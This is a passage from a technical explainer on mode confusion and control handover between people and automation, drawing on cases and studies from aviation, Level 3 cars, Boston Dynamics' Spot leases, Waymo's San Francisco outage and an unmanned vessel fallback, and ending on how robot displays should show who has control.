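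One repair is to keep the rule that Level 3 always ends in manual, and to tell the driver so. If the driver's model changes to match, the search reaches only the three pairs that agree. The driver has to remember one rule and nothing about the trip, but also has to notice the message. The engineer can test this by splitting "Level 3 ends" into two events, one where the driver notices the message and one where the driver misses it. A driver who still expects Level 2 and misses the message reaches the same error state as before. fka's simulator study suggests that experience may not teach the rule either.

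The other repair is to return to whatever mode the driver was using before Level 3. The car then needs two versions of Level 3, one entered from manual and one from Level 2, which look identical from the driver's seat. A driver who always expects Level 2 is now wrong only after entering Level 3 from manual, so the error state can still be reached, but by a different route. It disappears only if the driver also remembers which version the car is in, through what may be an hour of reading when nothing in the car calls for that fact. If the engineer adds an event in which the driver misremembers it, both error states come back. Showing the next mode in the takeover request would mean the driver doesn't have to remember, but it too relies on a message.

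Always going to manual is the better rule if we consider only how much the driver must remember. But the driver then loses steering help just when they are taking over, and if they wrongly expect Level 2, nobody is steering the car. Some mistakes are milder under the other rule, because the car steers when the driver thinks it will not.

### Six warning signs

In 1997 Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, and her colleagues listed six design features that tend to produce mode confusion. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues applied the list to the descent logic of a flight computer, which they based loosely on the MD-11 airliner's, making up many of the details. The examples of inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode change and missing feedback below come from their study, and the others come from accidents described earlier.

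| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One window at Strasbourg showed both vertical speed and slope |
| Inconsistent behaviour | If the aircraft is too fast, the pilot must apply the speed brakes; if it is too slow, the computer adds thrust by itself |
| Indirect mode change | The computer stops the descent and levels off when the aircraft exceeds a speed limit |
| Missing feedback | The mode annunciator does not change when this happens |
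| Limit on the operator's authority | At Nagoya, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode |
| Unintended side effect | At Bangalore, dialling in a new altitude probably also engaged open descent |

A reviewer can look for these signs in a specification without a model of any user, but after an early case study the group concluded that it also needed a simple model of how the operator sees the software. Using a model drawn from the pilot's guide, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the guide and the specification gave different conditions for leaving the cruise phase, so even a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly could be wrong about when that phase would end.

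The signs mark places to look, and many are harmless, like the mode change in a routine level-off. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed alerts for the indirect change in their descent logic, to announce that the descent had stopped or resumed. They left it to human factors experts to judge which indirect changes were hazardous.

Software can do part of this reviewing. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) set out to list every route into Roll, a mode that pilots never select directly because it takes over when another mode drops out. They began with 19 known routes, used the software to try to prove that there were no others, and added each exception it found, which brought the list to 21. People who knew the specification well had missed the two additions, though neither was surprising in retrospect. Some of the original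 19 also needed correcting. For instance, pressing a certain button led to Roll only if nobody pressed the heading button at the same moment.

Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for similar faults in a specification for a system with a driver. They found three ambiguities that led to 23 transitions where two manufacturers could follow the same text and build systems that behaved differently. In 52 transitions, the system did not properly communicate its internal state to the driver.

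### "Oops, it didn't arm"

The best-known use of paired state machines concerns an altitude error in a NASA study, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that stops the climb at the chosen height. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode called ALT CAP, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets vertical speed, which replaced ALT CAP with an ordinary climb with no altitude limit.

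The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and levelled off at about 5,500. The captain had armed it, but the autopilot had disarmed it. The only sign was a window on the annunciator, which changed from "ALT" to blank and stayed blank for more than ten seconds while the aircraft climbed the remaining distance.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, reduced the autopilot to two facts: which of four vertical modes is active, and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model has one, whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The two agree when

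pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed) or (ALT CAP is active)

Rushby left the altitude itself out of the model and treated "near the target" and "at the target" as events that can happen at any time, even in impossible orders. If this model contains no errors, a more realistic one will not either, but some of the errors the search reports could never happen.

The program took about a quarter of a second to find the fault: arm capture, come near the target, select vertical speed. Rushby then repaired the design and ran the search again, three times over:

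| Repair | What the next search found |
|---|---|
| Keep capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target | Pressing altitude hold on the way up disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it |
| Let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it | Pressing the capture button again during ALT CAP disarms capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
| Ignore the capture button during ALT CAP | No disagreement in any of the seven reachable states |

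Leveson and Everett Palmer, the NASA researcher who had reported the simulator case, proposed the first repair. They had found the original fault by inspecting a formal specification by hand. They warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but did not report the new surprise it created. The program found that surprise in a fraction of a second, which is a good reason to use such a program even on small designs.

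The final clean result is weaker than it looks because Rushby applied the last repair to both halves of the model, so the modelled pilot also knows that the capture button does nothing during ALT CAP. A real pilot who did not know this could press it and believe the level-off was cancelled. This mismatch starts as an augmenting state. Leveson's list also includes a button that has no effect when pressed, as a limit on the operator's authority.

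Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random. Errors appeared everywhere, so Rushby added a light that comes on whenever capture is armed and had the pilot check it before each action. The pilot's belief was then correct after each of the pilot's actions. This is a useful way to test whether a display gives enough information to someone who looks at it. Rushby aimed to explain the method and did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot.

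### Finding conflicts as dead ends

Rushby's approach requires guessing what the pilot believes. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais object to this in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014) and propose a method that uses Petri nets instead. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens sit in places and move when a transition fires. A transition can fire only if every place that feeds it holds a token.

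One Petri net model uses one token for the autopilot's mode and another for the pilot's knowledge of that mode. When the pilot changes the mode, or notices the autopilot changing it, both tokens move together. When the autopilot makes a change that the pilot does not notice, only the autopilot's token moves. Any later transition that needs both tokens in the old place can then never fire. Software can search for these dead transitions, so an engineer does not have to list every false belief a pilot might hold.

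Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot with features from several real ones, found three such hidden changes in it, and had ten pilots face all three in a simulator. The pilots had light-aircraft backgrounds and between 55 and 12,000 flying hours.

| What the autopilot did unasked | Pilots who met it | Noticed | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when told to level off, because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
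| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent, because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment, had recited the autopilot's logic until they had it right, and had practised recovering from all three situations shortly before. Even so, seven of nine did not notice that the aircraft was climbing towards traffic they had been ordered to avoid. Most said they had been busy programming the autopilot. They caught the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter as the aircraft neared its target altitude, but five of the ten took 18 seconds or longer to act, although they only had to press one button. In the descent, all but one of the pilots thought the autopilot had failed, much as the crews of the *McCain* and the *Manawanui*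 thought their steering had.

The dead transitions looked alike in the diagram but affected the pilots very differently. Some of the difference may come from the scenario, since every pilot met the three situations in the same order and the workload varied between them. The analysis also depends on a prior judgement about what pilots will notice. Pizziol and colleagues classed the unordered climb as hidden, although it appeared in red on the main display, because they expected pilots to miss it. They were mostly right, but a designer who thought the red figures adequate would have drawn a different diagram and found no fault.

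### Whose model, and does anyone look?

Each search covers only one model of the user, and users differ. Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, built a user model by interviewing a user of Rolland, a self-driving wheelchair, and checked it against a model derived from the wheelchair's program code. An interview gets closer than a manual to what a user really believes, but other users may believe something different. Since each search on a small model takes under a second, it makes sense to run several, using the manual's version, versions from interviews, and the version a person would bring from an older product. Rushby, for example, suggests checking what an A320 pilot knows against the A340. For the car in the worked example, "back to Level 2" and "always manual" are both worth running, because researchers have met drivers who expected each.

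Lapses of attention are harder to model. According to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), pilots fail to detect 30% to 40% of mode changes on the annunciator, even though a green box appears around each one. An engineer can add a "missed" event to every signal, as in the Level 3 example. But if the user may miss anything, almost every automatic change leads to an error state, so the search no longer separates good designs from bad ones, and it can't show which misses are likely. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs the search with a simulation that includes the passage of time. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader hazard analysis method from Leveson's group to interactions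 between human and automated controllers.

The number of states can also become unmanageable. The Boeing researchers estimated that a typical airliner has about 25 modes. If each could be on or off independently, there would be about 34 million combinations, and pairing each with every possible belief about which modes are on would give about a thousand trillion. Real modes exclude one another, so the true number is far smaller, and model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states. Joshi and colleagues found mode logic well suited to model checking because nearly all of it consists of on-off values and short lists. Continuous quantities such as speed and height are harder to handle, so engineers replace them with events like "near the target".

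Rushby argues that a system may be too complex to operate reliably if even the simplest adequate user's model of it needs many states. *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) offers some support for this. Vakil and Hansman asked airline pilots which mode transitions they found difficult, then counted the independent paths through the logic of each. The transitions that pilots had called complex also had high path counts. A designer can count these paths before any pilot has seen the system.

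All these methods need written mode rules, and a neural network trained to drive contains none. It may yield in one kind of traffic and push ahead in another, as if it had two modes, without anyone being able to list the modes or say what triggers the change. Such a car can still have written rules for switching the automation on, asking for a takeover and falling back, and an engineer can check those rules whatever software does the steering. But the search cannot determine whether the network will slow for a closed lane, because there is no state machine of the network's behavior to compare with the driver's belief.

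## Handover protocols and the gaps they leave

Written rules for asking a driver to take over must specify who drives between the request and the driver's response. The party giving up control can release it immediately and rely on the other to take over, or keep it until the other confirms.

Releasing control before the receiver accepts it risks a gap in which nobody is in control. If a car stopped steering when it asked the driver to take over, it would travel 98 metres at 130 km/h before a driver with the average takeover time acted, and the gap would continue if the driver never responded. Keeping control until the receiver accepts it risks an overlap, because the receiver may start to act before the giver knows about it. Overlaps can be dangerous, as the two pilots of the Paris 777 found, but they usually end as soon as the confirmation arrives, and both parties are paying attention.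 Keeping control until acceptance is therefore the better rule, except when the party in control has failed and can't keep it, as with the frozen console at Nogales.

### The pilots' spoken exchange

Pilots learn a spoken procedure for handing over control. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends it because many accidents had resulted from misunderstandings about who was flying, particularly between students and instructors. An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student immediately answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends checking visually that the other person has hold of the controls.

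Once the student answers, the instructor knows it is safe to let go. The instructor then repeats the first sentence so the student knows the answer was heard. If the instructor misses the answer, the instructor goes on flying, and the student can tell from the missing third sentence that the exchange is incomplete. When giving the controls back, the student keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls."

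An instructor may also take the controls without waiting for consent, and should then announce it calmly. The FAA wants the student off the controls at that point, because an anxious student can be very strong and the instructor might have to fight the student for control. *You have the flight controls*, a column from AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners, adds that both pilots should know who is *not* in control. The columnist, a pilot, reports often seeing exchanges go wrong.

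The procedure needs two people who are listening and have a few seconds to spare. It also cannot stop anyone from taking control silently, as the right-seat pilot did on flight 447. Software can enforce the exchange by refusing commands from a party that does not have control.

### Leases on a walking robot

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, can take commands from a person with a tablet, a customer's program or its own navigation software. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how the robot determines which one can control it. A program or tablet must hold a lease, a record of ownership, before it can move the robot. Each part of the robot can have only one owner at a time. A lease on the "body" covers the whole robot, and a program can split it into separate leases for the legs, arm and gripper.

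A program normally acquires a lease when no other program holds it and returns it when finished. In between, it keeps sending "keep-alive" signals. If these stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale, meaning another program may acquire it. If the old owner reconnects before another program does so, the lease becomes fresh again.

A program can also take the lease by force from an active owner. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human who knows what they are taking control from. The description doesn't suggest that the previous owner has to agree, so this resembles the unilateral steering transfer on the *McCain*. But when Spot's software rejects the previous owner's later commands, it returns a reason, which the *McCain*'s helmsman never got.

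The robot tells old owners from new ones by number. Every new lease gets a higher root number than the last. An owner that passes work to another program gives it a sub-lease, which adds a further number at the end. A lease numbered [6, 1] therefore outranks [5, 13], because the robot compares the first numbers first. The following case uses Boston Dynamics' own example, with illustrative lease numbers:

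| Event | Lease | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An operator acquires the robot with a tablet | [6] | The robot obeys the tablet |
| The tablet loses its connection and its keep-alive signals stop | [6], stale | Another program may now acquire the robot |
| An inspection program acquires the robot | [7] | The robot obeys the program |
| The program delegates to the navigation software, which delegates to the command software | [7, 1], then [7, 1, 1] | The robot walks its inspection route |
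| The tablet reconnects and the operator orders the robot to walk forward | [6, 2] | The robot rejects the command, because 6 is lower than 7 |

Without the numbers, the late command would interrupt the inspection, and the operator and the program would both be steering. The rejection also includes information about the current owner. If the tablet showed this, the operator would know at once that the robot was working and that somebody else had control. An operator who saw only that the command had failed might suspect a fault.

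### When nobody holds a fresh lease

The lease determines only who may command the robot next. Several other mechanisms determine what the robot does in the meantime.

First, Boston Dynamics requires any command for its Spot robot to walk at a given speed to include an end time, to prevent runaway commands. *Robot Services* advises programmers to send short commands repeatedly, so that the robot stops if their program fails. It also describes a software emergency stop that cuts motor power when a registered device fails to check in. Since software version 3.3, however, customers have been able to run Spot without that stop, according to *E-Stop Service*.

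If the radio link fails, Spot's standard response is to sit down and power off. In an edition of Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* for an older software release, the robot sits after three seconds and its motors shut off after eight.

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a program set its own timetable for responding to missed check-ins. One example records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts walking the robot back after 15, shuts off the motors after 25 and turns off the robot after 60. But a program that only acquires a lease gets an automatic policy with a single action, which is to mark the lease as stale, and the programmer can remove even that. If the lease owner stops communicating, the robot will usually stop because of its other settings, not because of the lease. It may not stop if the programmer has given it one long command, run it without the emergency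 stop and set no further policy.

A default can also disappear during a handover. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes an option that walks Spot back along its recent path if it loses contact. The option works only for the operator who was driving when it was switched on, so it won't work for a second operator who takes over unless they enable it too. Likewise, if a program has tied a keep-alive policy to its own lease, the policy disappears when the robot issues a new lease. The second operator can therefore know they hold a valid lease and still be wrong about what will happen if the link drops.

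### Ten seconds on the motorway

The rules for Level 3 cars specify both how the car hands control to the driver and what happens if the driver doesn't take over. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries began applying in 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

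When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand unless the car or the system has failed severely. The manoeuvre normally aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, with the hazard lights on, until the car stops or the driver takes over.

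Taking hold of the wheel ends a transition demand only if the system also finds that the driver is attentive, so a driver who grabs the wheel by reflex while half asleep does not receive control. The regulation also requires the car to check during the trip that the driver is available, and to issue a transition demand if a driver who seems unavailable ignores a warning for 15 seconds.

At 130 km/h the car covers about 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while stopping at the permitted rate. The system must therefore request a handover more than half a kilometre before its motorway section ends, because the regulation requires it to be able to stop before a planned event. An unexpected obstacle may be much closer, in which case the car has to brake or steer itself. The regulation separately requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. The ten seconds protect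 the driver from an abrupt handover, but the car is still responsible for avoiding a crash during that time.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out when the person becomes legally responsible for the driving. The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person in a position to use the controls. While an authorised system is driving, that person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the vehicle is driven, such as speeding, but still has other duties. If the car issues a transition demand, this immunity lasts until the person takes control or the time allowed runs out. Authorised cars must give people enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and respond safely if nobody takes over.

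Under the Act, responsibility passes to the person after a set time, even if they have not accepted control. Someone who sleeps through the demand to take over therefore becomes responsible for a car that is still steering itself. This gives people a reason to stay ready, but a sleeping person still cannot drive, so the car's duty to cope when nobody takes over matters more for safety. The government planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. A licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing journeys with no user-in-charge.

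The UN forum that maintains Regulation 157 also scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Drafts of the new regulation relied more on the manufacturer's own safety case and less on fixed limits like the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

### When taking over is worth it

The road rules set the procedure for a change of control but not when one is worthwhile. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats this as a problem of minimising a cost function shared by the person and the machine. At every step, one of them is in control, and each can either stay idle or act to change who is.

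When the person is in control, the machine gets control only if both act, so this handover always requires consent. When the machine is in control and both act, the person always gets control. If only the machine acts, it keeps control because the person has not accepted. If only the person acts, the attempt is an override, which succeeds with probability p.

Let D be how much more the future is expected to cost with the machine in control than with the person. Switching costs the person h, for example in attention, and costs the machine a. Compared with a future in which the person already has control, the options are:

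| What happens while the machine is in control | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | D |
| The person tries to override alone | h + (1 − p) × D |
| The machine asks and the person accepts | h + a |

Overriding alone is better than doing nothing when D is greater than h/p, where h is the penalty for switching and p is the chance that the override works. If h is 2, an override that works half the time is worth trying once D passes 4, but one that works one time in ten is worth trying only once D passes 20. A person with an unreliable override should therefore put up with much worse driving from the machine before trying it.

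An agreed handover always succeeds, so whether the machine requests one matters most when overrides are unreliable. With h = 2 and a = 5, an agreed handover is worthwhile once D passes 7. If an override succeeds with probability p = 0.1, it is not worthwhile for the person acting alone until D reaches 20. An override is the best option for some value of D only if p is at least h/(h + a).

The published rule needs a correction below that threshold. It prescribes an agreed handover whenever D exceeds a/(1 − p) and an override is not worthwhile. With h = 2, a = 1, p = 0.5 and D = 2.5, the rule chooses a handover with a loss of 3 over doing nothing, which has a loss of 2.5. The proof compares handing over with overriding but not with doing nothing. The simulated car described below used p = 0.6, just under its threshold of two-thirds, so this error could have affected that result.

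Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model only in simulation. For a car keeping to its lane, it cut the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the person in control. In a companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, descending to a set height:

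| Strategy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Switch by the model's rule | 40.5 |
| Person always in control | 43.2 |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 |
| Switch to the person whenever the error exceeds a set size | 55.3 |

The last row is a warning against handing over at every lapse in performance, which did worse than never handing over at all. But no people took part, and the researchers set the values of p by hand, at 0.3 for the start of the descent, 0.7 for the middle and 0.4 for the end.

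The two papers also define p differently. In *Flip-Team*, p is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which a designer can raise by making the controls respond faster. In the companion paper, it is the chance that the person overrides at all, which depends on attention and trust. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting an operator when this second p falls too low. A designer would need to know which p is low, since faster controls will not help an operator who is not paying attention.

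### The San Francisco backlog

A handover that requires agreement can only happen if someone is available to agree to it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city, and Waymo's robotaxis began to block streets.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for a remote check that crossing is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some replies came late enough to add to the congestion. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

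A request system can work for years and then fail within minutes, because delays build up only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose that 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo published no figures for its requests or delays, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A power cut affects every car in the area at once, so a company cannot plan its staffing on the assumption that cars will need help at different times.

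The cars stopped by default while they waited, which made things worse. Fortune reported that some stopped in place with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

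Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, which was the immediate problem. Waymo announced no change to what a car does while a request goes unanswered, which could matter if a future event affects the whole fleet but doesn't involve traffic lights.

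### Designs that leave a decision unowned

The accidents and systems described so far show five ways in which a design can leave an urgent decision to nobody:

| Design | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One party releases control before the other accepts it | A car's steering assistance switches off when the driver nudges the wheel, and the driver then relaxes their grip | Keep steering until the driver has clearly taken over |
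| The machine sends a request to someone absent or overloaded | Waymo's requests outnumbered the replies its staff could give | Check in advance that someone can answer, limit the requests, and set a deadline after which the machine acts |
| The machine suspends a safety function while waiting for a person | Uber's software held back braking for a second so that the operator could act | Keep the function running until the person's own command replaces it |
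| A timer runs out and nothing follows | A Spot lease goes stale and no policy covers what the robot does next | Attach an action to every timer, and carry it over to each new owner |
| Each layer leaves the decision to another | At Key Largo, the cruise control left braking to the driver, who expected the car to brake | Name one layer that must act if no other has |

A design can have several of these faults at once, as Uber's test car did, so the repairs need to be checked against one another. For example, if a machine acts when a deadline passes and a person answers just afterward, both can end up in control. A possible remedy, similar to Spot's lease numbers, is to number each request and have the machine reject answers to expired ones. The machine then needs to notify the person of the rejection, or the repair will create new mode confusion.

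### When stopping is the hazard

Several of the repairs rely on a default action, usually stopping, which can itself be dangerous. The two BlueCruise crashes killed people whose cars were standing still on fast roads, and a car that obeys Regulation 157 may stop in a motorway lane. The amended regulation reduces this risk by allowing a lane change during the stopping manoeuvre where that is safer. Spot's older user guide lists a lost signal among the conditions that can make the robot fall, alongside stairs and cliff edges. Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes the robot drop, and offers a setting that makes it sit before the power is cut.

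When Spot loses contact with its operator, walking back is not always safer than sitting down. With AutoReturn on, it may wander unsupervised, and if it gets trapped it may keep trying to return until its battery runs low. If something has blocked the old path, it may end up somewhere worse than where it lost contact.

The most direct evidence on choosing a default comes from *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), a Norwegian-led study that built a fallback for an unmanned vessel supervised from shore. It cites estimates that a remote operator on an inland vessel needs more than 20 seconds to take over, and that crews of conventional merchant ships may need minutes. The researchers followed the draft international code for autonomous ships, which requires a ship outside its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback, notify the operator and allow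 an immediate override. The ship may not change its voyage plan without approval.

Their system works in steps:

1. A fast monitor raises an alert when the camera shows something unusual.
2. Software marks the water in one camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else.
3. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, chooses one path or chooses to hold position.
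4. The vessel follows the path at one knot while the operator sees the choice and a short reason for it.
5. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

If the model returns no output or unusable output, or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position and notifies the operator. Joystick input has half its full effect from the first touch and reaches full effect as the machine's share of control fades out, and the machine resumes control if the signal fails partway, so the vessel keeps steering throughout the handover.

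Christensen and colleagues tested how well models chose a path in 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real images. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. Holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes (uncertainty range 31% to 60%), while the best model chose an acceptable action in 68% (52% to 80%). With only 40 scenes, these ranges overlap. The people judged from the same single image as the model, so their agreement does not prove that an action was safe.

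In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choice moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire in a minute, while holding course brought it an average of 4.3 metres closer. The model's results varied widely, with a gain of 19.5 metres in one scene and a loss of almost a metre in another.

On the water, the whole chain worked in five runs, though a person triggered the alert. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, longer than the 20 seconds an operator may need to take over. Other models answered in under ten seconds but scored slightly lower. The study used 2025 models, which later ones have surpassed.

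The objection to stopping is therefore valid where the default is always the same. A vessel still needs a default, because without instructions it drifts or carries on towards the hazard. Holding position was also the correct fallback for the selector itself, since the vessel had to do something if the model did not respond. A designer should choose the default according to where the machine is, and use stopping only where it is safe or when no better option has arrived in time.

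### A robot with a planner, a controller and a remote operator

Many newer robots divide their work in a way that combines all these risks. A slow planner, often a large AI model, decides where to go. A fast controller adjusts the limbs or wheels many times a second. A remote operator answers questions that the planner can't settle.

If a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, its planner needs 2 seconds for each plan, and its operator needs 20 seconds to respond, the robot travels 3 metres while the planner is working and 30 metres while the operator is responding. A controller that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can stop the robot in 0.56 metres. When a child steps out a metre ahead, only the controller can act in time, so it must have authority over braking even while the operator is driving.

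The five repairs apply to this robot as follows:

- The controller keeps following the current plan until the next one arrives. Each plan is numbered, so that a late plan based on an old scene cannot replace a newer one.
- The robot asks the operator only when somebody is available, and it carries on with a safe action while it waits.
- Collision avoidance stays on during every request and every handover.
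- Each plan has an expiry time and includes the action to take when it expires, such as pulling over to the edge of the pavement. The planner chooses that action in advance, while it still has time to consider the surroundings.
- If plan, operator and fallback all fail, the controller brings the robot to a controlled stop.

The fourth repair uses the ship study's approach, but the robot would choose its fallback before any alert, so it would always have one ready. The ship chose its fallback after the alert and had to wait for the model. The robot's choice could be a few seconds out of date, so the controller would still have to check that the path was clear.

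The controller cannot make every decision. It can avoid a solid obstacle but may not detect that a strip of smooth grey ground is wet concrete, or that a flag means there are divers below. Only the planner or the operator could identify such a hazard, and the robot may reach it before they have done so. The robot should therefore move slowly enough to stay on ground the planner has already examined.

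When nobody notices a hazard, no request, timer or fallback starts, so the machine keeps control even though the protocol is working as designed. The ship study's fallback ran only after an alert, and Christensen and colleagues relied on the vessel's ordinary navigation and its monitor to handle missed alerts. The diver's flag was the hardest hazard for the models they tested to recognise.

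## How a robot can show who is in control

A protocol for passing control can work as designed and still leave people confused, because they cannot see the software that applies it. When steering on the *McCain* moved to another station, the helmsman's only sign of the change was that the wheel stopped working. People who work with a machine or walk past it have to learn who controls it from lights, sounds, screens and the feel of the controls.

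### What people need to know

The accidents and experiments so far suggest five things that a person needs to know:

| What the person needs to know | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Who has control now | The *McCain*'s crew did not know that the lee helm had the steering |
| What their own input will do | The *Manawanui*'s officer ordered turns that the autopilot blocked |
| What the machine will not do | At Key Largo, the cruise control would not brake while the driver pressed the accelerator |
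| What change is coming, and when | Drivers in Gothenburg expected Level 2 after Level 3 and got manual driving |
| Why the machine refused a request | Other Gothenburg drivers kept pressing a Level 3 button that had no effect |

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb, drawn from 120 articles and revised after two rounds of comments from practitioners. Under its rule on modes, designers should always keep the current mode in view and show how the automation works in that mode, what its goals are and what will make it switch.

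That rule treats a mode as a property of the automation. It doesn't cover which of several people is giving the commands or which requests the machine rejects, and both matter once a robot has a remote operator. Jalaeian and colleagues also write that their rules still need testing in practice, so the rules are better used as a checklist than as evidence that a display works.

### Operators, remote operators and bystanders

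An operator standing beside the robot needs all five items, but can also see the robot move and can usually reach a stop button.

A remote operator needs the same information but receives it late. If the radio link takes 0.3 seconds in each direction, the screen shows who had control 0.3 seconds ago, and a command based on that display reaches the robot at least 0.6 seconds after the robot sent the status. Control may have moved in between, so each command should carry the number of the lease it relies on, as Spot's commands do.

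Remote operators also need to know their own role. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and separates remote control, in which the operator steers, from remote supervision, in which the operator steps in only when needed. A supervisor can be a backup operator, who watches and decides whether to take over, or a standby operator, who waits for the ship to ask. If two people each believe the other is the backup, both will wait and neither will decide whether to intervene. The screen should therefore show the operator's own role next to the name of whoever has control.

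A bystander needs to know only whether the robot will give way, whether a person is operating it, and how to make it stop. Mode names would not help someone who cannot command the robot.

### Driving the signal from the right place

When a machine takes commands from several sources, a part of its software called an arbiter decides whose commands reach the motors. Spot's lease check is an example. Any display of who has control should take its information from the arbiter. A button that changes the display directly is simpler to build, but the display then shows what the person asked for, which may differ from what they got.

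Suppose a remote operator is driving a warehouse robot at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker three metres away. The worker wants to stop and load it, and presses "take control" on a tablet:

| Time | What the arbiter does | Display driven by the button | Display driven by the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Obeys the remote operator | "You have control" | "Requested. Remote operator has control" |
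| 0.2 s | Refuses, because the remote operator has not released control | "You have control" | "Refused. Remote operator has control" |
| 1 s | Still obeys the remote operator | The worker steps into the aisle, expecting the robot to stop | The worker stays clear or calls the operator |
| 2 s | Still obeys the remote operator | The robot reaches the worker | The robot passes |

The reflex controller, the fast software that brakes for obstacles, may still stop the robot, but it is now the worker's only protection. The same fault can mislead someone who did have control. If the tablet loses its connection and the arbiter returns control to the planner, a display driven by the button will keep showing "You have control" until someone closes the program.

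A better design follows these rules:

- A button press changes the display only to "requested". The arbiter's reply changes it to "granted" or "refused".
- Each message from the arbiter carries a time. A display that has received nothing for half a second shows "unknown" instead of the last known owner.
- The lamp on the robot and every screen use the same message, so they cannot show different owners for longer than the link delay.
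- The robot labels each command with its source. If the motors are carrying out commands from anyone other than the owner on display, the robot reports a fault.

The last rule is needed because an arbiter can also fail. A programming error might let an old command through to the motors, and a lamp that relied only on the arbiter's records would not show it.

### What tests of displays have measured

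In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology asked drivers who they thought was in control. They reviewed 23 dashboard displays from 20 car brands and built 45 generic Level 2 displays by combining three graphics for adaptive cruise control, five for lane keeping, and three ways of handling the hands-on-wheel rule: an icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", the icon alone, or nothing. Each of 1,080 drivers with Level 2 experience saw a picture of one display and answered questions about who was controlling speed, who was steering, and whether they had to hold the wheel.

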